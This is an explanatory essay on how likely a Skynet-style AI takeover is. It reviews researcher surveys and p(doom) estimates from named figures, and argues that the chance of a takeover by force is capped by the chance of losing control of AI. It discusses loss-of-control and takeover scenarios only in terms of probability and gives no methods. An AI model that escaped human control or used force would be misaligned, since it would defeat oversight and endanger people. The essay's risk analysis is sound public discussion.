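Some surveys measure whether researchers find a catastrophe plausible, not how probable they think it is. Best Life's *36% of Scientists Are Afraid Robots May Inflict "Judgment Day" on Humans* reports on a New York University survey of 327 researchers, 36 percent of whom agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The statement didn't mention robots, and someone who agreed with it may still put the chance at 2 percent. Julian Michael, who led the survey, said that some respondents were thinking of renegade machines and others of ordinary geopolitical disasters involving AI.

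A small poll in October 2026 points towards the scenario in which people direct the use of force. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of the 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews thought the greatest dangers were how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society.

### What named people have estimated

A "p(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99 percent. Elon Musk has said about 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, between 10 and 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun gives no figure but thinks doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These estimates aren't directly comparable, because some people use "doom" to mean extinction,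 while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary of the article uses "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten.

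Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). He added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, and Axios quotes him calling such numbers "a wild guess".

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). His statement is the closest of these to Skynet because it concerns control, although losing control does not require anyone to use force.

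The estimates are mainly evidence that informed people take the danger seriously. Hubinger knows far more than most people about how Anthropic's models behave, but nobody has a record of predicting events like this one.

### Loss of control sets the ceiling

A Skynet-style outcome is a loss of control in which the system also uses physical force on a large scale. It therefore can't be more probable than loss of control as a whole, as long as that term covers specialised military systems too:

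$$P(\text{Skynet}) = P(\text{loss of control}) \times P(\text{large-scale force} \mid \text{loss of control})$$

If loss of control were 10 percent likely, and a fifth of such cases involved force on that scale, a Skynet-style outcome would be 2 percent likely. A robot takeover would be even less likely, since the force could come from missiles or hired soldiers.

People often break this rule because details make a story easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason.

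AI researchers did something similar in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median answer of 5 percent when researchers were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a severe loss of power. The median was 10 percent when the question specified that the cause was people's inability to control AI, though the first question already covered that case and so its probability can't be lower. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the change of wording doubled the median.

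The ceiling applies only to estimates of loss of control. Many published figures are for human extinction or permanent loss of power, and a Skynet-style outcome may involve neither. They also cover other disasters, such as a pandemic that a terrorist designed with AI. The 10 percent figure in the AI Impacts survey could therefore be higher or lower than the probability of a Skynet-style outcome.
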